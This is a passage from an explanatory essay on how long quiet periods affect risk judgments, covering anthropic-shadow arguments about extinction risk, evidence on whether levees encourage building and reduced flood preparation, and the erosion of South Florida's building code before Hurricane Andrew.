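All of this assumes that the hazard stays constant. Gallagher made the same assumption about floods between 1958 and 2007, and found no sign that a flood in one year made another more or less likely the next. Other hazards change. AI's capabilities, for example, differ from year to year, so earlier years without a disaster are partly evidence about a different danger than today's.

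Discounting old evidence makes sense in such cases, but it shouldn't make people steadily more relaxed. The discounting model that Gallagher tested reduces the weight of old quiet years as well as old floods, and it keeps the starting belief. If each year's evidence loses 15 per cent of its weight annually, an endless run of quiet years never counts for more than about 6.7 years of records. Someone whose starting belief was 4 per cent, and carried the weight of ten years of records, would therefore never go below about 2.4 per cent. The simple discounter at the beginning of this section discards his starting belief, so his estimate has no such floor and falls towards zero.

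### Disasters that would leave nobody to count them

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history misleadingly reassuring. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the pasts that nobody could have survived to observe.

In their simplest example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Picture 100 planets like this. Fifty have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with people on them, and only five of these, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the ratio is

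(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence at all for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, though less so where evidence comes from beyond the Earth. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, for example, whether or not anyone there survived.

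The main published objection is that survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But a planet is more likely to have survivors if disasters are rare there, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

The volcano example shows how. Suppose that people have lived through 11 million-year periods with one eruption in total, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Their chance of surviving this long would be about 0.14 per cent if the rate were 1 in 2, and 39 per cent if it were 1 in 11. Their survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given that they survived, having had just one eruption favours the higher rate, but only by about 4 to 1. Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate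 by about 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head would reach the same odds when comparing a 1 in 11 chance of heads with a 1 in 2 chance.

The algebra is short. If *p* is the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance of surviving one, the probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) × *q*^*k*

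The danger of dying appears only in the last term, which doesn't contain *p*, so it cannot affect which value of *p* fits best. Ćirković and colleagues give a formula of the same form when they extend their model to a series of disasters.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike people on Earth, she could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone there. But if she finds that none did, she has the same evidence about volcanoes as they do, and Thomas sees no reason for her to reach a different conclusion. The usual comparison with survivorship bias fails for a similar reason. A researcher who seeks out centenarians learns little about whether their diet prevents heart attacks, because everyone had to have reached 100 to be in the sample. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their survival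 would be impressive evidence that it does. Thomas thinks humanity's position could be closer to the second case than the first.

The objection seems to hold under both leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their world. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies both theories to the Cold War. It starts by treating a 99 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as equally likely. Given that humanity survived, both theories favour the lower risk by 90 to 1.

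The theory behind these arguments is still unsettled. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) proposed another framework in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* because they found problems with both leading theories. Self-indication favours heavily populated universes too readily, and self-sampling can give different answers depending on who counts as an observer. Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

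Still, little of the original warning holds up. Survivors' histories contain fewer disasters on average than the real rate would produce, but survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5 only if they refuse to count their survival as evidence. Even leaving survival out can make just a modest difference to the estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to set an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters using the ages of planets rather than the Earth's survival. They put the typical wait for such a disaster at 2.5 billion years or more, with 95 per cent confidence. Thomas counts survival as well and gets 4.5 billion.

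The issue hardly arises for floods, fires and air crashes, because almost everyone survives to record them. It also matters less than it might for dangers people have created, because their history is too short to be very reassuring anyway. *Homo sapiens* has lasted some 200,000 years, and if natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the odds of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 45 per cent chance of not happening in that time.

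## Do levees and other protections make people careless?

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, lengthens the time between floods. A town with a 1 in 20 chance of flooding each year has a 21 per cent chance of going 30 years without a flood. If a levee lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 100, that figure rises to 74 per cent. Residents can also point to the levee as a reason to stop worrying.

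The geographer Gilbert White described how flood protection can make people careless in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, a 1942 dissertation that the University of Chicago published in 1945. His best-known line, quoted in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, is "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." In its introduction to an interview with White, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits him with showing that levees and dams can increase damage, because unsuspecting people build on the land behind them.

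The *levee effect*, also called the safe development paradox, refers to three things that can happen separately when protection such as a levee is in place: people build more in the protected area, households there prepare less, and a flood that gets past the levee does more damage than it would have otherwise.

*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from Bangladesh. Many people moved to the village of Char Jabbar after new levees went up there in 1964. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died there. But the same storm killed hundreds of thousands along that coast, so it is hard to say how many of the deaths in Char Jabbar were related to the levees.

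### How much building would cancel out a levee?

The expected yearly loss from flooding is roughly

*p* × *V* × *d*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a flood, *V* is the value of the property in its path and *d* is the share of that value that a flood destroys. Suppose that a flood in an unprotected town would do $100 million of damage, and that a levee cuts the yearly chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

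| | Yearly chance of a flood | Loss in one flood | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 20 | $100 million | $5 million |
| Levee, no new building | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Levee, property doubles | 1 in 100 | $200 million | $2 million |
| Levee, property grows fivefold | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 million |

Property would have to grow more than fivefold to raise the town's expected loss above what it was without the levee, but any growth increases the loss from a single failure. A national government that pays for many such towns might reasonably consider only the expected loss, but a town that a $200 million flood would bankrupt must also consider the loss from a single failure. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard that encourages wider use of what it makes safer, including AI safeguards that lead companies to deploy their models more widely.

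The fivefold threshold is too high because it assumes that all floods do equal damage. A levee stops the smaller floods but not the largest. Suppose the town has a 4 per cent yearly chance of a flood that does $50 million of damage, which the levee would stop, and a 1 per cent chance of one that does $200 million, which it wouldn't. The expected loss is $4 million a year without the levee and $2 million with it, so property only has to double to cancel out the benefit. If households also prepare less, so that each flood destroys a quarter more of what it reaches, property only has to grow by 60 per cent.

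Levees can also increase some flood risks even if nobody builds more or becomes careless. A levee failure can be worse than an ordinary flood because the water arrives suddenly and may have no way to drain. Researchers modelled the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi and found, according to UC Davis, that it prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farms. But up to a third of the houses behind it, and 22 per cent of the commercial buildings, face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without it. The levee also pushes water elsewhere, adding up to 8 feet to flood levels in Hannibal, Missouri.

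Levees seem to reduce losses on average. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) found them the most effective measure in US metropolitan areas, where they cut flood losses by up to $20,000 per policyholder. But an average like this can overstate the benefit of levees if few of them happened to fail in the years it covers.

### Do levees attract houses?

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared changes in the pace of house-building after a levee was built with changes over the same period in areas without one. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

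A 50 per cent faster growth rate produces much less than 50 per cent more houses. Suppose an area with 1,000 houses would have grown by 2 per cent a year, and a levee raises this to 3 per cent. After 30 years the area has about 2,430 houses instead of 1,810, or a third more. This extra growth isn't nearly enough to cancel out the levee's benefit in either of the examples above, but it makes a failure a third more expensive.

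Governments may also intend people to build behind a levee. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, point out that governments often build flood defences partly to open up valuable land near ports, jobs and services. Only growth beyond what was planned is unintended. People also build in risky places where nothing in particular reassures them. Lin, McDermott and Michaels found that in densely built areas along the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, net new housing construction from 1990 to 2010 was higher on land prone to rising seas than on safer land. They think subsidies and poor information can't easily explain this, and that people accept the risk to live near a city.

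In the United States, the link between levees and building seems to have weakened. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023, Nature Sustainability) examined thousands of levee systems, using about 70 years of annual land-use data aligned by the year each levee was finished. After that year, urban growth sped up more in the protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties, although it slowed in some individual counties. The researchers think this effect gradually reversed, possibly because of regulation and legislation.

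One problem with this explanation is that federal floodplain rules often don't apply behind levees. Communities in the federal flood insurance programme must restrict building in the official floodplain, for example by requiring new houses to stand above the expected flood level. But in *Unnatural Disaster*, Larry Buss of the Army Corps says that floodplain management ends behind a levee that meets the programme's standard, and all kinds of development can follow. The rules could still apply behind many levees, because most don't have the necessary certification. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, found that only 17 per cent of those in the national database did. Certified levees may protect more than their share of the population, though. Another possible explanation is that the best land behind levees had already filled up.

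The evidence that federal policy can keep people from building in dangerous places is better where no levee is involved. In 1982 Congress made at least 1.4 million acres of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts ineligible for infrastructure grants, subsidised flood insurance and rebuilding funds. More than 40 years later, development there was 83 per cent less dense than on comparable land, according to Carrier Management. In neighbouring areas it was 37 per cent denser than on comparable land, so some of the building had probably just moved there. The law changed only who would pay, so it could work without changing anyone's mind about hurricanes.

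Builders have also shown some restraint more recently. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that Americans have built 844,000 homes in floodplains since 2001, fewer than if builders had ignored the floodplain when choosing sites. Abedin, Zou and colleagues found in *Deciphering spatial-temporal dynamics of flood exposure in the United States* (2024) that the rate of development in flood zones fell steadily from 2001 to 2019, and that most counties with more frequent floods were better at avoiding these zones.

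The boundary of an official floodplain might create false security in the same way as a levee. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, argue that it does, because 24 per cent of all developed land in the counties they studied lies within 250 metres outside that boundary. Their growth figures support this only weakly. Developed land in that strip grew by 18 per cent between 2001 and 2019, compared with 17 to 20 per cent in every zone farther out and 13 per cent inside the floodplain. If the boundary had been attracting builders to its outer edge in those years, the strip should have grown faster than the land beyond it. The concentration of buildings there may just reflect that many towns grew up beside rivers.

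### Do people behind levees prepare less?

Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed a new subdivision in Stockton, California, where much of the land is below sea level. Its levee met the federal standard of holding back a "100-year flood", one with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. They sent questionnaires to 500 of the 1,284 households and received 114 usable replies, mostly from well-educated professionals.

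Of those who replied, 65 per cent rated their risk of flooding as low or non-existent. Most thought a flood about as likely as a house fire, although the paper puts the chance of a flood over a 30-year mortgage at 26 per cent and the chance of a fire at 4 per cent. Only three people could correctly define a 100-year flood. Two had asked their estate agents whether the property was in a floodplain, and the agents had said no. The agents were officially right, because land behind a certified levee doesn't count as floodplain.

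The survey shows that residents were confused about the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that the levee caused the confusion, because it had no comparison group without a levee. The paper also concludes that residents believed the levee protected them from all flooding, a stronger claim than its results support. Only 6 per cent said they faced no risk, and someone who calls a yearly chance of 1 in 100 "low" isn't obviously wrong. Also, 20 per cent of respondents had flood insurance, compared with a national average of 1 per cent outside official floodplains. The true share in Stockton may have been lower, since people who return a questionnaire about floods are probably more interested in floods than their neighbours are.

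Di Baldassarre and colleagues report clearer signs of a mistaken belief in four communities in north-eastern Italy. On a scale from 1 to 5, informed residents' agreement that flood defences made people feel safe averaged 4.49, a feeling that may be reasonable. But their agreement that the defences removed the possibility of serious damage averaged 3.92, although no levee can remove that possibility. Other surveys found that some households in protected parts of Germany and France took more precautions than those in unprotected areas. The German households were also more likely to have flood insurance, which Di Baldassarre and colleagues attribute to how the German insurance system works.

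Vinnakota and Ziff measured what people bought, rather than what they said about preparation in questionnaires. A new levee lowers the risk of flooding as soon as it is finished, but it affects insurance terms only if the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later certifies it. Certification lowers premiums, which should encourage people to buy insurance, but it also relaxes the insurance requirement for many mortgage holders, which should have the opposite effect. Because construction and certification happen at different times, the researchers could study people's responses to each separately.

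The researchers followed 195 places that gained one of 165 new levees, using records from 1980 to 2022, and compared them with places whose levees came at least four years later. In the three years after construction, take-up of flood insurance was on average 1.6 percentage points lower, from a starting level of 8 per cent, a fall of about a fifth. The true fall could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 3 points. For the 40 levees with recorded dates for both construction and certification, the researchers found no further change after certification that they could distinguish from chance.

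The paper also estimates that households saved $1.9 billion on premiums, but this seems to be an error. The calculation multiplies the premium by 20 per cent of all households, but it was the number of insured households that fell by 20 per cent. With the 1.6-point fall in the share of households insured, the same figures give about $158 million.

When people behind a levee prepare less, more of them could die if it fails. Along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, only the west bank has a long embankment, so Ferdous and colleagues could compare places with different levels of protection. In the 2017 floods, three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one, although similar shares of the land flooded. Of the two towns compared, the one with stronger levees had two deaths per 100,000 and the other had one. These rates rest on very few deaths.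 The rural ones amount to roughly three deaths among about 111,000 protected people and one or two among about 146,000 unprotected people. A single capsized boat could have reversed the result, and the researchers advise caution.

### False security or a sensible saving?

Someone who cancels flood insurance after a levee is built may understand the risk perfectly well. If the levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 and the premium stays the same, the policy pays out only a fifth as often. A one-fifth fall in take-up looks modest by comparison, though the protected households probably reacted more strongly than that average, because a levee often covers only part of a town. If 40 per cent of the policies were behind the levee and nobody else cancelled, half of the protected owners must have cancelled. Even that could be sensible, and Vinnakota and Ziff do not try to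 judge whether it was.

To show false security, a study has to compare what people believe with the risk they face. To show that the levee caused it, the study must also compare them with similar people without a levee, or with the same people before it was built. The Stockton and Italian surveys recorded beliefs but didn't make this second comparison. Vinnakota and Ziff made a good one, but they didn't record beliefs. The studies of house-building can't distinguish families who misjudged the risk from those who understood it and wanted a cheap house near work. Ding and colleagues go too far when they interpret faster growth as a clear change in how people perceive floodplains.

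*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox. It classified 69.6 per cent as presenting conclusive evidence of the effect and 5.4 per cent as reporting that it was absent or reduced. But 42.9 per cent of the studies measured only exposure, meaning the people and property in the way of a flood. That share has been rising, and reached 68.8 per cent among papers from 2024 and 2025. The reviewers argue that exposure alone can neither confirm nor refute the effect, because it leaves out what people believe and how well they could cope. A count of case studies may also exaggerate how common the effect is, because researchers tend to pick places where they already suspect it.

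These studies leave out factors that could change the answer a great deal. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, simulated individual households deciding where to live as levees changed their risk. In a simplified setting, the size of the levee effect depended mostly on things like population growth and the chance of the levee failing. In a model of a real coastal community, household behaviour, including how strongly people disliked risk, mattered more.

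As flood defences improved in Europe, floods became less destructive to whatever they reached, the opposite of what we would expect if protection generally made people careless. *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* (Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 1,729 damaging floods from 1950 to 2020, then modelled each one again with one factor at a time held at its 1950 level to estimate how much that factor had changed the damage. Economic growth raised losses by 270 per cent. Falling vulnerability, meaning that a flood destroyed a smaller share of what it reached, lowered them by 63 per cent. Together, the two effects multiplied losses by about 1.4 (3.7 × 0.37), so lower vulnerability offset most of the effect of growth. Deaths fell nearly fivefold between the 1950s and the 2010s.

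The fall in vulnerability is strong evidence against a general slide into carelessness, but weaker evidence about levees in particular. Paprotny and colleagues say they did not model the levee effect, and they did not compare protected areas with unprotected ones. Vulnerability also fell for reasons that required no vigilance from households, such as better warnings, newer buildings and a shift from farming and industry to services. People behind levees could have become less careful even as these changes made them safer.

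Even where households do prepare less, governments may pay more attention. Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe a cycle, seen in the Netherlands, for example, in which a levee attracts building and the new buildings then justify a higher levee. A town's safety comes to depend on whoever maintains its levee, and maintenance can also lapse. Vinnakota and Ziff knew of 99 levees that FEMA had certified at some point, and eight of them were no longer certified.

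## How do building codes weaken when no storm comes?

A building code sets minimum standards for the design and construction of buildings. Like a levee, it protects people only if someone maintains it, but its weakening is harder to notice because paint and shingles hide the faults in buildings. *Code erosion* is the gradual weakening of safety rules or their enforcement through exemptions, substitutions and missed updates. Investigators have studied it most closely in South Florida, where a hurricane in 1992 exposed more than 30 years of it.

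### South Florida, 1957 to 1992

Dade County, which includes Miami, adopted the South Florida Building Code in October 1957. Miami-Dade County's *History of the South Florida Building Code* traces the code to a group of local governments that wanted to replace their inconsistent rules, rather than to any particular storm. The code was widely thought to be the strongest in the country.

*The determinants of residential property damage caused by Hurricane Andrew* (Fronstin and Holtmann, 1994) describes how the county's Board of Rules and Appeals, which interpreted the code, then relaxed it. The table combines its examples with those in *Construction for Hurricane Conditions* (Yaxley, 2000), an article by a forensic engineer.

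| Year | Earlier requirement | What builders could now use |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Nails to fasten roof boards | Power-driven staples |
| 1970 | Plywood wall boards | Masonite, a pressed hardboard |
| 1980 | One layer of heavy roofing felt | Two layers of lighter felt |
| 1984 | Plywood roof decking | Waferboard, made of pressed wood |

Each change would have been easy to accept. Roofers could work faster with staples than with a hammer, and two layers of light felt aren't obviously worse than one heavy layer.

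Builders also had influence over the county commission, which appointed the board's members and had the final say on changes to the code. In *Do Builders' Bucks Buy Political Power?*, written for the Miami Herald, Getter (1992) analysed 17,268 contributions to commission candidates and found that building interests gave about 27 per cent of the money between 1980 and 1990, with a peak of 38 per cent in 1986. Builders' representatives told her that contributions got them a hearing but did not secure votes. Homeowners found it harder to raise money for contributions. An officer of a homeowners' federation said that a fundraising party might bring in $1,000 or $2,000, while one developer could give $1,000 at a time.

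Meanwhile, inspections became more rushed. The county expected each inspector to make 22 inspections a day in 1985 and 29 in 1990. At 29 inspections in an eight-hour day, an inspector has less than 17 minutes for each, including the drive. A retired inspector told Getter that an inspection could take half an hour or an hour in the 1960s and 1970s. Investigators who followed one inspector in 1990 saw him make 38 inspections in a total of 64 minutes.

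The county had warnings about its building inspections. In 1976 a grand jury, a panel of citizens that in Florida can investigate public agencies, concluded that the county had given in to building industry pressure over inspections. In 1990 inspectors testified to another grand jury that many of their inspections had been inadequate or falsified. But a county official told USA Today that no major hurricane had struck South Florida directly since 1950, and he thought this had made people complacent (Gomez, 2017).

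Complacency can't be the whole explanation, because the board approved staples only four years after the county adopted the code. A construction boom and cheaper materials would have put pressure on the code anyway. Because no storm came, nobody saw what the changes had done to the houses.

### What Hurricane Andrew exposed

Hurricane Andrew struck on 24 August 1992, destroying about 25,000 homes and damaging another 100,000. The damage did not closely match wind speed. Fronstin and Holtmann describe a subdivision called Country Walk where sustained winds reached no more than 97 miles per hour, yet every home was destroyed. In another subdivision, eight blocks south and closer to the eye, very few homes were destroyed or badly damaged.

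Fronstin and Holtmann estimated separately how wind speed, housing quality and changes in the code affected the probability of substantial damage. They used a two-limit Tobit model, a form of regression for outcomes with a floor and a ceiling, such as the percentage of homes destroyed. Newer homes suffered more damage than older ones, which they attributed to the erosion of the code. *Emergency Decisionmaking During the State of Florida's Response to Hurricane Andrew* (Maher, 1993) reports that a Miami Herald investigation also found that houses built since 1980 were 68 per cent more likely to be uninhabitable after the storm than earlier ones.

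Fronstin and Holtmann also suggested that insurance had replaced sturdy construction. Mortgage lenders had begun to require home insurance, and an owner whose insurer will pay for a new roof has less reason to pay for a strong one, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Better forecasts and easier evacuation may have had a similar effect, since people no longer needed a strong house to survive a storm. That explanation would fit the low death toll, but the researchers did not have the data to test it.

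A house's age is an imperfect guide to the code it was built under. Many of the surviving homes dated from the mid-1950s or earlier, before the code existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoddy Housing Poses New Woes for Floridians*. Their builders had used thick concrete walls and heavy roof boards, whereas later builders tended to do only what the code required. Some of the gap between old and new homes therefore exists because early builders exceeded any minimum, not because the code weakened. However, older houses have had more time to rot and rust, which should have made them do worse.

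Pita, Pinelli and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Hurricane Andrew Insurance Claim Data for Residential Buildings*, examined 68,000 insurance claims and found that close to the hurricane's track, newer buildings did worse on average than older ones, but where the winds were milder they did somewhat better. The results were preliminary because the researchers still lacked good estimates of wind speed. If the results are right, a moderate storm in the 1980s would have made the cheaper materials seem harmless, because the newer houses would have come through it slightly better than the older ones.

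The home builders' research arm, the NAHB Research Center, had another explanation. Its *Assessment of Damage to Single-Family Homes Caused by Hurricanes Andrew and Iniki* (1993) says that the winds exceeded what the codes had designed for. That may be true of the worst-hit places, but it can't explain the damage at Country Walk. According to the Los Angeles Times, a team of wind engineers also estimated that winds near the ground peaked at 110 to 125 miles per hour, which houses that met the code should have survived.

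### Weak rules or weak enforcement?

The text of a code can weaken, as it did when the board approved staples and waferboard, or enforcement can weaken while the text stays the same. A code can also fall behind because nobody updates it. Dade County published new editions every year or two until 1972, then let as many as five years pass between them. Builders were by then using products not anticipated in the 1957 code, such as factory-made roof trusses. Inspectors usually accepted an engineer's letter certifying that the trusses met the code, but the trusses failed repeatedly in the storm.

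Several investigations suggest that poor enforcement did more damage than the weaker code itself. According to Maher, engineers working for a large insurer inspected 121 houses in areas with sustained winds below 120 miles per hour and found that 70 per cent had damage traceable to code violations. *OSB Ban Called Big Mistake*, a trade magazine article, reported that a state-sanctioned team blamed the loss of roof boards mainly on nails that were too far apart or had missed the beams underneath, rather than on pressed-wood panels. The magazine's readers in the timber business had a stake in the question. Yaxley likewise argues that most of the damage came from failure to follow the code, so stricter rules would achieve little without better compliance.

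According to Maher, the grand jury that investigated after Hurricane Andrew criticised the board for approving materials that contributed to the destruction, and for conflicts of interest, poor records and undue influence from the industry. *Improving Construction Methods Through Code Changes Makes a Difference*, an online discussion among building officials, quotes the grand jury's description of South Florida as "a community dependent upon the building industry to police itself".

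We can't tell from Fronstin and Holtmann's results how much each failure contributed, because the rules and the inspections got worse over the same years. Weaker rules also make poor inspections more dangerous. A house built well above the minimum can survive a few missed nails, but once the minimum falls and builders do no more than meet it, a house with the same mistake can lose its roof.

### How small exemptions add up

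Suppose a cheaper way of fastening roofs saves $400 on each new house but adds $15,000 to the damage the house suffers in a major hurricane. If such a hurricane has a 1 in 40 chance of striking each year, the extra damage averages $375 a year and cancels out the saving in a little over a year. But there is a 47 per cent chance that no major hurricane strikes for 30 years.

A builder who puts up 500 houses a year would save $200,000 annually, which is a good reason to attend the board's meetings. The people who will pay for the damage have no comparable reason to attend. Many of them haven't bought their houses yet, and when they do, they won't be able to see how the roof is attached.

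Codes can also weaken because a board compares each proposal with the current rules rather than the original ones. If five changes each make a roof 10 per cent weaker, the roof ends up with 59 per cent of its original strength, though nobody voted for a cut of that size. An organisation's staff can drift away from a safety standard in much the same way.

Larger cuts happen too. In 1985 Florida's legislature required coastal buildings to withstand winds of 140 miles per hour, but the standard fell to 110 after a campaign led by builders, according to the Los Angeles Times. The force of wind rises with the square of its speed, so this reduced the force a building had to withstand by 38 per cent.

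When a building code weakens, it puts people at risk more slowly than cancelling insurance does, because it affects only the houses built afterwards, but the damage is much harder to reverse. A county can restore a strict code in one vote, but the houses it approved in the meantime will still have weaker roofs, which are hard to replace. If the number of houses in a county grows by 2 per cent a year, 45 per cent of them will be less than 30 years old, even if builders never replace an old one.

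### Florida's second code

A month after Hurricane Andrew, an unnamed county official told the Los Angeles Times that it was "treason" to oppose any safety measure, but that the costs would look clearer "when the commotion dies down". The county adopted a stronger code before that happened, within seven months according to the Miami Herald's *In the wake of past catastrophes, Hurricane Andrew and ValuJet lessons*. A mandatory statewide code followed in 2002, with the strictest wind rules reserved for Miami-Dade and neighbouring Broward County.

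Gaps in Florida's building rules and their enforcement appeared early. In 2001 Miami-Dade's commissioners voted 8–3 to let developers choose who inspected their projects (Ross, *Builders win right to choose project inspectors*, 2001). A year later the Miami Herald found that Broward had no way to enforce its new wind rules, according to a summary by the journalists' association IRE (2002). Florida's north-western Panhandle was exempt from rules on protecting windows and doors from flying debris, and a bill to end that exemption was awaiting the governor's signature in 2007 (Claims Journal, 2007).

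Four hurricanes in 2004 gave the new code its first major test. In one county, nearly 30 per cent of the surveyed homes built under the new code that faced Hurricane Charley's strongest gusts lost no shingles, while every surveyed home built under the previous code had some damage, according to Claims Journal's *UF Study Shows Fla. Homes Built After 2002 Sustained Less Damage* (2005). But Dehring and Halek's *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?* found that houses built under federal coastal guidelines suffered more damage than houses built before the guidelines. Dehring and Halek point out that an ineffective code, like a levee, can make people feel safer than they are.

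After the 2004 season, Florida's building commission redrew its wind maps. It raised the wind loads that houses in South Florida had to withstand, but cut them by 20 per cent in much of the rest of the state and by up to 35 per cent around Jacksonville, according to Gomez. A builders' representative said that the state had been "over-designing". The cuts might have been an unjustified weakening of the code or a reasonable correction. The commission had new data from four storms, but Jacksonville had largely escaped all four, and its luck in one season is weak evidence that it needs less protection.

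The biggest change to the system came in 2017. Until then, Florida had adopted the latest national model code every three years and amended it to suit local conditions. Some legislators wanted to freeze the state's code or update it only every six years. The compromise that passed kept the three-year cycle, but Florida would now start from its own existing code and choose which parts of the new model code to add. The law also lowered the share of commissioners needed to approve a change from 75 per cent to two-thirds.

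The change reduced the votes needed on the 25-member commission from 19 to 17. Builders and contractors held ten seats, so if they voted together, they needed seven allies instead of nine to weaken the code. They could still block any proposal to strengthen it, because the other members had only 15 votes. Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, said the change sickened him, while the president of the state's home builders replied that it had not altered any building rules.

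Florida's building code had not shown the feared weakening by 2024. The state scored 95 out of 100 in both 2021 and 2024 in ratings from the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), an insurer-funded research group. IBHS's *Rating the States* (2024) reports that Florida had extended its requirement for sealed roof decks statewide and had adopted a new wind standard before the national model code did. But it warns that Florida could miss improvements to the model code because the state no longer adopts them automatically.

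After Hurricane Ian struck in September 2022, IBHS used aerial and other remote images to survey more than 3,600 single-family homes. It found no structural damage in any of the 455 built under the modern code, though with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent, and images from above may miss some kinds of damage. IBHS gives two figures for total damage, which includes damage to roof coverings and walls. By one, homes built under the modern code had roughly half as much damage as older homes, and by the other, 80 per cent less. Some of the difference is probably due to wear on older roofs rather than to the code. Still, this is the opposite of what happened near Andrew's track, where newer houses did worse.

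### After the same hurricane

Even after a disaster, a state may not adopt a strong code. Hurricane Katrina devastated Louisiana and Mississippi in 2005. Louisiana had a uniformly enforced statewide code by 2008. Mississippi's governor wanted one too, but the legislature blocked it, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Damage Would Be Less Extensive with Stronger Building Codes*. The state adopted a code in 2014 but allowed towns and cities to opt out.

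Texas had some of the most lenient building standards in the country when Hurricane Harvey hit in 2017, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster* (2017). The storm revived discussion of stronger codes there, but Texas ranked 16th of the 18 Atlantic and Gulf states in 2024. None of the 18 has introduced a new residential code with uniform statewide enforcement since 2008, according to IBHS's *Virginia edges Florida for first, Louisiana climbs three spots, Mississippi most improved* (2024).

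IBHS publishes its ratings every three years, most recently in 2024. Half of each score depends on the code and the rules for enforcing it, and the rest on training and licensing.

| State | 2012 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Florida | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Louisiana | 73 | 82 | 91 |
| North Carolina | 81 | 88 | 85 |
| Massachusetts | 87 | 78 | 77 |
| Mississippi | 4 | 29 | 44 |
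| Delaware | 17 | 17 | 23 |

The scores leave out a lot of local effort. All three of Delaware's counties have strong codes, according to A.R. Siders, a University of Delaware researcher quoted by Scientific American. A state's score can also rise without a stronger code. Mississippi's latest gain came from licensing and training contractors.

### How often do codes erode?

The South Florida case can't show how often codes erode, because people investigated it only after it ended in catastrophe. If a county weakens its code and no hurricane comes, there is no damage to investigate. The same is true where a code holds for decades, as California's earthquake law for schools largely has.

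The IBHS ratings are less vulnerable to this problem because they cover every state on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, whether or not it has had a storm. Between 2012 and 2021, scores rose in ten of the 18 states, stayed the same in three and fell in five. Between 2021 and 2024, they fell in eight and rose in at least seven. Declines were common over these 12 years, but no more common than improvements. Most of the declines were small, though Massachusetts and Maine each lost nine points by 2021.

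Quiet years didn't always bring a decline. No hurricane made landfall in Florida between late 2005 and September 2016, yet the state slipped only to second place in the 2015 ratings. In January 2024, Virginia's housing board voted ten to three against a proposal to roll back its newly adopted code. In 2023, however, North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto to block new building codes until 2031. The state was already using a model code from 2015. The freeze lowered its 2024 rating by only one point (changes to its rules on protecting windows and doors lowered it by two more), but IBHS expects the score to keep falling as the code ages.

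Codes could have weakened more in practice than these figures show, because IBHS scores the rules for enforcement and does not check how carefully inspectors work. A similar rating in 1990 might well have given high marks to a South Florida county whose inspectors had to visit 29 sites a day.

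## What happens inside organisations that go years without an accident?

The pressures that weakened South Florida's building code also exist inside companies and agencies, where they are harder to see because changes don't require a vote. A crew finds a quicker way to do a maintenance check, or a manager drops a test that nothing has ever failed. If no accident follows, the change seems harmless.

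### Drifting towards a boundary nobody can see

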